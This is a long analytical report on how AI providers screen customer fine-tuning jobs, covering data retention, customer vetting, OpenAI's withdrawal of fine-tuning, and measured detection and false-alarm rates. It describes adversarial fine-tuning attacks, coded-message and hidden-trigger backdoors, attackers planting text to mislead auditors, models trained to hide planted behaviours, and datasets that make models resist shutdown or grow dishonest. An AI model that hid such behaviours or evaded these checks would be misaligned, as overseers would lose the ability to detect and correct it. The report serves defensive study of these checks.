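| Short retention of flagged traffic | AWS, for most OpenAI models | Flagged prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Automated systems |
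| Short retention of all traffic | AWS, for Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | AWS employees |
| Storage under the customer's control | Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems | A window of traffic that the customer holds or encrypts | The customer's own staff |

Automated review without storage exposes people least, and it can still detect patterns across exchanges if the provider discards the text but keeps a tally of alerts for each account. Microsoft presumably does something similar, since it can detect recurring abuse by exempt customers. A tally would catch best-of-N jailbreaking, because a long run of forbidden requests stands out even without the text. It would not catch Houze's attacker, whose questions look innocent individually and never raise an alert.

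Keeping only flagged traffic has the same blind spot. It could also mean that the provider stores the most text from the customers whose text is most sensitive. A self-harm filter might flag most of what the helpline receives, while a shop's chatbot would rarely trigger a filter, so the provider would store almost none of its traffic.

Human review is more intrusive than automated review, but it makes enforcement fairer. A trained reviewer can recognise a cry for help that software has flagged as a threat before the provider cuts off a service that people depend on. To limit the intrusion, a provider could allow human review only when it is about to restrict an account, or only with the customer's consent. OpenAI's design relies on consent, letting customers who want to appeal choose to share the relevant text.

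If most anomalies show up over hours or days, as Douglas suggests, keeping logs for a week instead of 30 days might still catch a large share of them, and it would shrink the helpline's log from 6,000 messages to 1,400. An attacker who spread the work over several months would escape detection with either limit. Anthropic's announcement says only that detection needs data from "a meaningful period of time", so customers can't judge whether a fourth week would improve detection enough to justify keeping the extra messages.

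Storage under the customer's control comes closest to satisfying both sides. It allows comparison across days without giving the provider readable text that it could lose or have to surrender in a lawsuit. However, a court could still order the customer to produce the text, and a small charity would have to run and secure the storage itself.

Abuse is harder to stop when the customer is the source of it. OpenAI's system sends OpenAI a signal it can act on. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts that go directly to the customer, which works well against a thief or a rogue employee but would only warn a dishonest customer to be more careful. Anthropic offers the system only to organisations it considers eligible. Much of the protection therefore comes from deciding whom to trust before monitoring begins.

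## The case for controlling who may fine-tune instead of reading their data

A provider can also decide whom to trust before training begins and then not inspect the training file. It might let almost anyone fine-tune and make customers responsible for their data by contract. Or it might accept only customers it has vetted, offer only older or smaller models, or stop offering fine-tuning. Either approach could avoid running the helpline's 4,000 messages through the provider's filters, though under the second the helpline might not be able to fine-tune at all.

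### Leaving the data to the customer

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* described Tinker at its 2025 launch as a way to adapt models from companies such as Meta and Alibaba. Fortune (2026) reports that Tinker brings in the company's revenue and that the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses it to improve AI performance on financial tasks.

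Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers must make sure that their data suits their purpose, complies with the law and doesn't violate anyone else's rights. The company accepts no liability for the creation of tuned models. It reserves the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, with software or by hand, and it can suspend a customer immediately for breaking its acceptable use policy.

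These terms don't show how much Thinking Machines screens, because it could read every file or none without breaching them. They make the customer responsible for keeping harmful data out. In return, the company promises to use the data only to provide the service and comply with the law, and to keep it only as long as those purposes require. It also promises not to train its own models on the data or share it with others who want to improve theirs.

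Fireworks AI, which also hosts fine-tuning, gives customers more control over where their data sits. Its *Secure Training* offers three arrangements. Customers can upload a file to storage that Fireworks manages and delete it as soon as the job finishes. They can keep the file in their own cloud storage, let Fireworks read it there during training, and then withdraw access. Or they can run the training program themselves and send the data in batches of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. In all three, Fireworks keeps checkpoints and logs for 30 days, or less if the customer asks. Once the model is in use, Fireworks doesn't store prompts or outputs by default.

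These rules limit what Fireworks stores, but they don't prevent it from reading the data. Tokens encode the same text, and for an open-weight model the table that turns them back into words is usually public. Fireworks could therefore filter each batch as it arrived. Its guide doesn't describe such a filter, but a privacy guide might not mention one even if Fireworks used it.

The best reason to let customers judge their own data is that they usually understand it better. The helpline's managers know that the alarming messages came from people asking for help, and they already answer to trustees for how they treat those people. A filter can use only the text. The Microsoft customer whose classifier failed the data check because of violent lines would not have had this problem with a provider that left the judgement to its customers.

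### When a rejected customer can go elsewhere

Inspection also prevents less if a rejected customer can train a similar model elsewhere. Qi and colleagues stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model in 2023, and the work has become easier since. *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (AWS, March 2026) announced that customers could tune these open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several from Qwen and DeepSeek, without managing any machines. A month earlier, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (AWS, 2026) announced an interface compatible with OpenAI's, which should make it easier to move a project between the two companies. AWS may check these jobs too, but a customer that trains on its own hardware faces no check.

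A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and its data check has an 80% detection rate. The check stops eight of them. If 75% of the rejected customers then tune an open-weight model elsewhere, the number of harmful models prevented is

$$10 \times 0.80 \times (1 - 0.75) = 2$$

The provider has read 10,000 files to prevent two harmful models. Nearly all of the files are harmless, and many are confidential. The result depends heavily on the 75% figure, and there seems to be no public estimate of it.

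The share of rejected attackers who go elsewhere is probably high when the provider hosts a model that anyone can download, as Tinker and Fireworks often do. It should be lower when the provider's model is closed and more capable than the open alternatives, because a rejected attacker then has to settle for a worse model. The share also depends on skill, because someone who can upload a file to a hosted service may not be able to set up training on rented machines. If every hosted service stopped checking because the others had, that person could easily go elsewhere too.

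The argument also doesn't apply to accidents. A company that has unknowingly weakened its model's safeguards would presumably rather fix the problem than take the same data to another provider. Almost none of these customers would go elsewhere, so a check prevents nearly all the harm it detects. Because harmless-looking data can cause such accidents, the availability of open-weight models is a reason to doubt the data check, but little reason for a provider to drop the model check.

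### What a contract can enforce

Contracts deter customers who expect the provider to find a breach and who have something to lose when it does. Bridgewater is a known company with assets and a reputation to lose. A fraudster using a false name and a stolen credit card risks neither, and may already have done what they wanted with the model by the time the provider closes the account.

A provider that never looks at customers' data will mostly learn about breaches from other people, such as victims, journalists or the police. Reserving a right to monitor helps a little, because customers can't be sure the provider won't use it. But it also means the helpline can't promise callers that nobody at the provider will read their messages. Thinking Machines' wording gives the company flexibility, but it leaves the customer uncertain about both safety and privacy.

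Letting customers download weights weakens enforcement further. Tinker's terms allow customers to download the weights of certain open models, including the versions they have tuned. Departing customers normally get 30 days to retrieve their data and weights. Thinking Machines doesn't give those 30 days to customers it expels for a breach, but they may have downloaded the weights long before.

Those terms do not allow downloads of the company's own models without its written consent. In July 2026, however, Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and that customers could also tune the model on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads the weights or a modified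 version. It forbids uses such as writing malicious code and encouraging self-harm, as well as disabling the model's safeguards for such purposes. Users are also responsible for anyone they let use the model through their own products. Thinking Machines has no evident way to see whether someone running Inkling privately follows the policy.

Honest customers have to interpret the rules themselves. The Inkling policy bans automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as healthcare and social services. The helpline's classifier probably complies, because it only decides the order in which counsellors read the messages. The policy also bans processing sensitive information about individuals without authorisation, and it is less clear whether people who texted a counsellor have authorised this. Microsoft's filter might wrongly accept or reject the helpline's data, but the helpline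 would learn the result before it had built anything. Under a contract, it might discover its mistake only after someone complained.

### Vetting customers and limiting models

A provider that vets customers could ask for an organisation's registered name, its owners, a person responsible for the project and a description of the purpose. This is still scrutiny, but the people being checked applied for the service and can withdraw if they find the questions intrusive, an option the helpline's callers never had. Vetting may also take less work than reading files. OpenAI said that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service, so a provider of that size would have far fewer organisations to check than files.

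Vetting customers suits some projects especially well because they have legitimate reasons to use data that looks harmful. When Anthropic first let customers fine-tune a Claude model, in July 2024, it demonstrated the service with a moderator for internet forums. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reported that fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at classifying comments, including insults, threats and explicit content, from 81.5% to 99.6%. A training file for that task would normally contain many examples of all three, so a toxicity filter might well reject it. Someone who knew the customer and its purpose would understand why the examples were there.

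At first, Anthropic offered that service only for Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family, and only in one AWS region. Customers had to request access through their AWS account team or a support ticket. The two customers it featured were SK Telecom, one of South Korea's largest telecommunications companies, and Thomson Reuters. Anthropic promoted Haiku as fast and cheap, so it may not have chosen a small model for safety. It said its tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but the announcement included no test results to support this.

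The service became generally available to AWS customers in November 2024, when AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Claude 3 Haiku as tunable in the Oregon region, and lists no other Claude model, but that entry is out of date. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku became a legacy model in that region on March 10, 2026, which ruled out new tuning jobs, and AWS removed it on September 10. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which covers training on scores instead of example answers, lists no Claude models. So AWS customers apparently can't tune any Claude model now.

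Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API, but it invites interested customers to ask their Anthropic contact. Organisations with such a contact can therefore still seek access privately, but the helpline probably doesn't have one.

Haiku's retirement also shows a practical problem with offering only older models. If the provider retires the old model without adding a successor, the restriction becomes a ban on fine-tuning. Even before then, open-weight models may surpass the old model, giving customers less reason to accept the provider's conditions.

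### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else.

OpenAI will shut down most of the tuned models soon afterward. It announced in October that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, along with the models customers had tuned from them. A model trained in the first days of January would therefore run for little more than a week, unless the customer could arrange dedicated capacity. OpenAI had already scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal in October.

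OpenAI hasn't presented any of this as a safety measure. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompts had become "cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The notice it added to its 2024 announcement gives no reason. One participant in a developer forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed that OpenAI was short of computing capacity, but offered no evidence.

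Whatever the motive, the ban's timetable sorted customers by past activity, whereas vetting would judge whether they could be trusted. Past activity is a sensible basis for winding down a product with the least disruption, but a poor measure of who deserves trust. The helpline, which has never tuned a model, lost access in May and had no way to argue its case. A dishonest customer could keep training until January if it already had a tuned model in regular use.

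If OpenAI is right about prompts, closing the service harms customers less than it would have in 2023, and could improve privacy in some cases. The helpline could put 30 labelled messages in each prompt as examples instead of uploading 4,000 for training. With 200 new messages a day, the provider's systems would process those 30 people's words 200 times a day, but a zero data retention contract could cover the prompts, whereas at OpenAI it can't cover a training file. The helpline would have to test whether 30 examples were enough. Some customers already think prompting isn't enough. In another forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that prompting and document retrieval didn't produce a consistent personality.

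### Whom vetting misses and whom it excludes

A provider can confirm who a customer is by vetting it, but not what the customer's data will do to the model. A reputable bank could upload a harmless-looking dataset and end up with weakened safeguards, just as an unknown company could. An approved customer can also have its API key stolen or, like the helpline in the earlier example, sell its classifier to a loan company that plans to use it differently. Vetting therefore complements a model check but doesn't replace it.

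Vetting customers also tends to favour large ones, which have account managers, lawyers and a public record, and bring in enough money to justify the provider's time. Microsoft already limits its exemption from human review to managed customers, and Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible for exceptions to its 30-day retention rule. A three-person charity might be just as trustworthy but find it much harder to prove. Mistakes also do more harm than in a data check, because a wrongly rejected organisation can't fine-tune at all and may never learn why, whereas a wrongly rejected file delays only one project.

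A provider could reduce this bias by accepting other evidence, such as a charity's registration or a reference from a hospital it works with. It could also use vetting to decide how much to inspect instead of whom to admit. An unknown customer would go through the ordinary data check, while one that had identified itself and explained its purpose could get an exemption for the category its work requires. The helpline could then be exempt from the self-harm filter, and the provider could still test the finished classifier.

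### Where customers go after a withdrawal

OpenAI's withdrawal could leave more tuned models unscreened than before if its former customers moved to services that check less. So far there is little evidence either way. In July, Axios reported growing demand for open-weight models, but attributed it to companies looking for cheaper AI they could customise and did not mention OpenAI's withdrawal. AWS introduced its OpenAI-compatible interface in February, three months before OpenAI announced the withdrawal, so the interface wasn't a response. The forum threads record individual customers' worries, but don't show how many have moved or where.

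Customers who leave OpenAI also don't have to accept weaker checks. Microsoft still tunes OpenAI's models and inspects both the data and the result.

Sawers reports a different view from Laurie Voss, head of developer relations at the AI monitoring company Arize. Voss thinks a small group of companies with specialist teams and their own computing clusters is training more than ever, while everyone else has turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around an unmodified model. If Voss is right, most former customers will produce no tuned model to screen, and the rest will increasingly train on machines they control, where neither data checks nor vetting apply.

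## How well screening detects harmful fine-tuning

For jobs that stay on a hosted service, the case for inspection depends on its detection rate and its false positive rate. OpenAI and Microsoft describe their checks but don't appear to publish either rate. The 80% detection rate in the earlier example was invented. Researchers who trained harmful models through OpenAI's service found a lower rate, in what is probably the broadest public measurement.

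### Three ways to check a job

The check that needs the least compute is a classifier, a small model that scores each training example for categories of harm. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes this as providers' current practice. But a classifier can miss some harmful datasets because each example looks harmless on its own.

A provider can also send the finished model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. Such a test will usually miss a hidden trigger.

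In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model as an auditor that could both read the training file and question the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10. It can use the file to decide what to ask. For example, if many examples share an odd instruction, the auditor can add that instruction to a harmful request and check whether the fine-tuned model complies where the original refused.

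### What the auditor caught

Egler and her co-authors recreated eight published attacks and trained five harmless models for comparison. They trained all 13 models through OpenAI's service, using versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so every attack had already got past OpenAI's own checks. Some of the harmless datasets were deliberately hard to judge, such as text in Kashmiri and insecure code written for teaching. Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set.

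The team also ran the attack files through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged nothing in most of them. The two files with the most flags contained examples from HelpSteer, a public dataset and one of the five harmless datasets. The classifier flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer itself. In a file that hid a few harmful examples among HelpSteer's, it flagged none of the harmful ones. A provider that ranked files by their share of flagged lines would therefore have rejected HelpSteer before most of the attacks.

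The auditor did better. The table shows how often it detected harmful models when the threshold allowed zero, one or five false alarms in the 100 audits of harmless models.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard set of 330 harmful prompts | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The file and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
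| The same, plus harmful prompts adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor detected 23.1% of the harmful models by reading the data alone, 19.4% by using the standard prompts alone, and 56.2% with all the tools together. Much of the improvement came from letting the auditor adapt the standard prompts to what it noticed in the data. A provider loses this improvement if it checks the data and the model without using either check to inform the other.

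Another useful tool summarised the whole file. In one attack, 10 of 1,000 examples were harmful. An auditor that read 20 lines at random would have only an 18% chance of seeing one of them:

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

The summary tool had a cheaper model read every line, 100 at a time, which helped the auditor find an attack it otherwise tended to miss. It is also the most intrusive tool, because it instructs the cheaper model to copy any suspicious line in full. An audit of the helpline's file could therefore collect many of its most distressing messages in one report.

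Audits of the same model often gave different scores. To reduce this variation, the team passed the results of ten audits to another auditor, which could investigate further before giving a final score. With access to the file and both models, this method detected 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, while a single audit with the same access detected 5.6%. A single audit of this kind cost about $1 and took several minutes. Ten audits would cost about $10, plus the final review. The total is still modest compared with the $120 the team paid on average to train a model.

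A newer auditor would probably catch more. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, and say it was already better than earlier models at working out codes from a few examples. They chose it over the stronger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. A provider could face the same problem with its own best model. There seems to be no published repeat of the study with a current model. Attackers can also adapt, for example by telling the auditor, in text added to the file, that the data is safe. The researchers' attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they warned that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

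### Why most alarms would be false

The 1% false positive rate in this study means one false alarm in 100 harmless audits, which is very little evidence for setting a threshold. When the team allowed no false alarms, detection with all tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Removing only the tool for running code reduced detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at the 1% level, but only from 60.1% to 59.5% at the 5% level. The loss of the code tool is unlikely to explain such a large drop at the 1% level. More likely, one or two harmless audits happened to receive very high scores and raised the threshold.

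The 100 audits also covered only five datasets, while a large provider receives thousands. Even if the audits had been independent, one false alarm in 100 would give a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate of almost zero to about 5%.

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful jobs are presumably rare. The share of flags that are correct is called precision:

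$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here π is the share of jobs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. There is no good public figure for π, so assume that 10 of every 10,000 jobs are harmful. With the study's best result at the 1% level,

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.562}{0.001 \times 0.562 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.05$$

The provider would flag about 6 harmful jobs and 100 harmless ones, so about 5% of the flagged jobs would be harmful. It would miss about 4 harmful jobs.

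Catching all ten harmful jobs would raise precision only to 9% if the false positive rate stayed the same. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 36%, even if the auditor missed four of the ten. If the true false positive rate were 5%, only about 1% of flagged jobs would be harmful. The assumed share of harmful jobs matters just as much. If it were 100 in every 10,000, precision at the study's rates would be 36%.

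These numbers make automatic rejection hard to defend, because a provider that rejected every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each harmful job it stopped. Flags are more useful for choosing which jobs to review. A reviewer would examine 106 jobs instead of 10,000, though nearly all of the customers whose data the reviewer opened would have done nothing wrong.

False alarms also affect some customers more than others. The auditor gave the protein dataset a high score because it misclassified the contents as false medical information, and gave the teaching code a high score because someone could misuse it. Customers in medicine or computer security might therefore be flagged repeatedly, and auditing the same file again wouldn't necessarily clear them.

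Some of the false alarms had a real basis. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful or coherent. Egler and colleagues counted the model as harmless because its dataset was benign, but a provider might reasonably want to know about this behavior.

### Harm from harmless data

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safeguards, and later work has looked for the cause. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets and trained the model on its own answers. The resulting models were much less harmful than models trained on the datasets' original answers. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from what is new to the model in the data, and less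 from the training process itself. This is a problem for customers, who usually fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

Standard safety tests can miss the damage from fine-tuning altogether. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can judge when it is appropriate to share personal information. For example, an assistant that knows about someone's illness might mention it to the person's doctor but shouldn't mention it to a new colleague. They trained GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 3,000 examples each from several public datasets, then tested the models on 493 scenarios in which an assistant with access to personal details had to decide what to disclose.

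After training on empathetic conversations, the two models' privacy scores fell by 24.3% and 20.4% relative to the originals. After training on customer-support conversations, they fell by 17.1% and 18.9%. Training on school maths problems had almost no effect. Scores on a test of harmful tasks changed by at most 2%, so a provider that relied on such a test would have seen no reason to block the models.

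A controlled experiment by Goel and her co-authors suggests why this happens. They wrote two sets of answers to the same office tasks. In one set, the assistant asked for permission before using information from emails or files, while in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. Both sets completed the tasks equally well, and neither violated anyone's privacy. Models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5% of their privacy score, while models trained not to ask lost 70% on average. The models trained not to ask had apparently learned to treat any information they could access as available to use, and they did so far beyond office work.

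The helpline's classifier faces little risk of this kind because it returns only a level of urgency. But if the helpline later trained a chatbot on its counsellors' replies, the training data would be empathetic, personal and well meant, much like the data that caused the harm in this study. The chatbot could pass a provider's tests for self-harm and violence and still repeat what a caller had said in a setting where sharing it was inappropriate. Microsoft's four categories don't include privacy. OpenAI's 13 include sensitive data, which may or may not cover judgements about when to share information.

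Even a developer that controls all of its own data can miss that data's harmful effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and learned only after release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

### Test scores that change from run to run

Even when a test measures the right kind of harm, a single result may be a poor guide. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small base models on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each training run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as the order of the examples. They then sent 440 unsafe requests to each of the 150 resulting checkpoints and measured the share it fulfilled.

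In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The second model fulfilled about 40 more of the 440 requests, although a customer would have uploaded the same file for both. Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single model several times, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Every fine-tuned model in the main comparison consistently scored as substantially more harmful than its base model. A test can therefore detect a large loss of safety more reliably than it can rank two similar models. If a provider blocked models that scored above 0.78, an honest customer whose model scored close to that mark could fail, resubmit the same file and pass. The customer would also learn little from the failure about what to change.

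A provider could reduce this problem by testing each model several times, averaging the results and retesting any model that came close to the limit. It could also link resubmissions of the same file, so that passing once by chance wouldn't erase earlier failures. These measures take more computing time but don't require reading more of the customer's data. The models in the study had at most seven billion parameters, and larger ones may behave more consistently. The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini, but OpenAI gave them too little control over the training for a direct comparison.

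### Predicting a file's effect before training

A test can reveal only the harms that someone thought to look for, so researchers have also tried to predict a dataset's effects. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, by Chen and colleagues, linked character traits to directions in a model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues list it among the methods that could screen training data.

Goel and colleagues used a related technique to find the examples that damaged privacy most. They recorded a model's internal activity on responses that protected personal information and on responses that leaked it, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, *v*, is a direction that points towards protecting privacy. They then scored each training example by how far its own internal activity, *h*, pointed the same way:

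$$s_i = h_i \cdot v$$

A strongly negative score meant that the example pushed the model towards leaking. The lowest-scoring examples tended to be long first-person accounts of feelings and experiences that received sympathetic replies, while the highest-scoring tended to be detached, practical exchanges. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of the empathetic conversations and trained again, the privacy loss fell from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, so more than half of the loss remained in both models. A helpline that applied this filter to its chatbot's training data might also remove the conversations that best showed how a good counsellor listens.

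Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate the effect of training. They ran the training examples through the original model and averaged its internal activity. Then they added this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha\,\bar{h}$$

Here *a* is the model's normal activity on a question, *h̄* is its average activity on the training data, and α is a number that sets the strength of the effect. If the answers change, training on the file should change them in the same way. The method doesn't change the model's weights, and it took about 20% of the computing time needed to train and test the model.

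The test datasets contained no obvious sign of what a model would learn from them, and neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o found anything wrong with them. The simulation did predict changes in the model's answers, but its accuracy varied widely. In one Qwen model, training raised the share of answers that named the panda as a favourite animal from 13.4% to 30.0%, and the simulation predicted 25.8%. For Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader, the share rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, but the simulation predicted only 22.0%. For New York as a favourite place, the simulation predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the share fell to 3.4%.

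The researchers also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but a provider couldn't choose α that way without already knowing the answer. Each of the bias datasets consisted entirely of examples selected to produce the effect, which makes the signal stronger than it would be in a mixed file. The method is a promising way to decide which files need closer attention, but a provider couldn't fairly use it as grounds for rejecting a customer.

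*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes using similar tools to identify the concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones in a dataset, so that the developer can decide which concepts the model should learn. Honest customers might find this advice before training more useful than a screening result afterwards.

Ye and colleagues have since built a much larger test for such methods. Using an automated search, they found 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, such as making it resist being shut down or recommend self-harm. Each dataset has about 150 examples. They asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose an effect of each from a list of eight. Many datasets had several effects, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers were right in 63% of trials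 and an AI model, GPT-5.6, in 86%.

Part of the AI model's score came from often choosing resistance to shutdown, an effect that two-thirds of the datasets caused. When only the effect that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the model still scored 57%, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. A provider's task is harder because nobody tells it that a file has a hidden effect or gives it a list of eight to choose from. The datasets are also artificial, many of the effects are small, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same data again.

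### Reading the model's internal activity

A provider that hosts a model can examine its internal activity as well as its answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs a few ordinary prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and compares the internal activity. It filters out changes that reflect writing style and uses the size of the remaining change as a warning score. The method doesn't need examples of harmful behaviour or the customer's file.

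Parekh tested the detector on models trained on medical advice, some of it harmful. It separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A test based on the models' answers found nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%. Training on harmless legal material or random text didn't set off the detector.

The main experiments used a model with half a billion parameters, the largest model had two billion, and the only harm tested was bad medical advice. In a comparison of four model families, which used files with 5% harmful examples, only three scored at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, although the abstract reports the perfect score for all four.

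The threshold that Parekh proposes would flag up to 2.5% of clean models. Among 10,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful, that could mean 250 false alarms. Even if the detector caught every harmful job, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. It is encouraging that the detector perfectly separated harmful models from clean ones in a small experiment, but a provider would need to test thousands of varied, harmless models to learn whether it could set a stricter threshold.

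Computing time is less of an obstacle. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which presents another detector for tampered models, reports that an audit takes about 0.55 hours on one graphics processor if the provider has already stored the original model's answers for comparison, and 2.7 hours if it hasn't. A large provider that tunes thousands of models from the same original could reuse those answers, and so spend less computing time per audit than a small provider.

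### What each stage adds

Classifiers belong at the start of screening because they take little compute and can stop openly harmful files. But a customer's training file is more useful as a guide to testing the model, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditBench* how hard that testing becomes without the file. They built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator then had ten guesses per model to identify the behaviour without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts by chatting with the models, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

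That tool helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and much less with models trained on sample conversations, which are what customers' files usually contain. Every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless one. These results weaken the earlier argument that a provider can delete the file and retest the model when better tools arrive. Retesting would still find some problems, but without the file the auditor would lack its best source of questions to ask the model.

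Testing the finished model adds the most protection against accidents, provided the tests cover the kind of harm involved. Adding privacy scenarios like those Goel and colleagues used would close one known gap without exposing any customer data. A provider could also compare each tuned model with its original and warn the customer of any large decline, even if the model passed, and for accidents that warning may be enough.

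Monitoring a fine-tuned model in use can catch attacks that stay hidden until the attacker uses them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tested this on models that had learned to exchange harmful messages in code. A simple detector, trained to read the model's internal activity as it processed each prompt, identified the attacks with over 99% accuracy. It worked even on types of code it had not been trained on, because the model has to understand a coded request to answer it, and that leaves traces in its internal activity. The study covered only this family of attacks, and the researchers had not trained the detector for others that hide information in harmless-looking answers.

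The detector had low to moderate false positive rates, which matter more here because it checks every prompt instead of every fine-tuning job. At 200 messages a day, a 1% rate would falsely flag about two of the helpline's messages daily, so the provider would have to wait for a pattern of flags before acting.

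## How much providers should disclose about their screening rules

If most of the jobs that a check flags are harmless, most rejection notices go to honest customers. In the earlier example, about 100 of the 106 flagged jobs were harmless. These customers need an explanation so that they can fix the problem or object, but the other six could use the same explanation to disguise a file better and get it past the check.

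A provider can disclose that it screens fine-tuning data, which categories of harm it looks for, where it sets the thresholds, why it rejected a particular job, and how often its checks are wrong. Some of these disclosures would help an attacker much more than others.

### What three providers disclose

The table compares OpenAI and Microsoft with Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service tunes open-weight models.

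| Item | OpenAI | Microsoft | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it screens | Yes, the file and the model | Yes, the file and the model | Reserves the right to monitor, but doesn't say whether it does |
| Categories | 13 for the model; a general reference to its usage policies for the file | Four, for both checks | Forbidden uses, but no screening categories |
| Thresholds | One per category for the model, without figures | A severity level for the file and a failure rate for the model, without figures | None described |
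| Reason for a rejection | Failed categories for the model; a general notice for the file | Failed categories | None described |
| Error rates | None published | None published | None published |

The gaps in the last column may simply mean that Thinking Machines has no check to describe.

OpenAI gives a better explanation when a fine-tuned model fails screening than when a training file does, even though a file is easier to correct. Its notice about a rejected file doesn't identify the category or the line that caused the rejection. Microsoft names the category in both cases. Four of OpenAI's 13 published category definitions are also vague because they refer back to its own policies. "Sensitive", for example, means sensitive data that violates those policies.

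AI companies have generally been more willing to publish rules than to explain how they apply them. Klyman reports in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that all ten leading developers studied in 2023 published what users could and couldn't do with their models. Only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

### What customers could do with more information

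Customers' complaints show what these gaps cost them. Each is one person's account, so together they don't show how often checks go wrong.

*Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how a customer ran every line of a training file through the company's public moderation tool. The post first reports that the tool flagged no lines, and later that it flagged hardly any. OpenAI still rejected the file. The customer asked whether the training check was stricter than the public tool or added up small risks across the whole file. Either could be true, since the rejection notice mentions "too many examples" that violate the rules.

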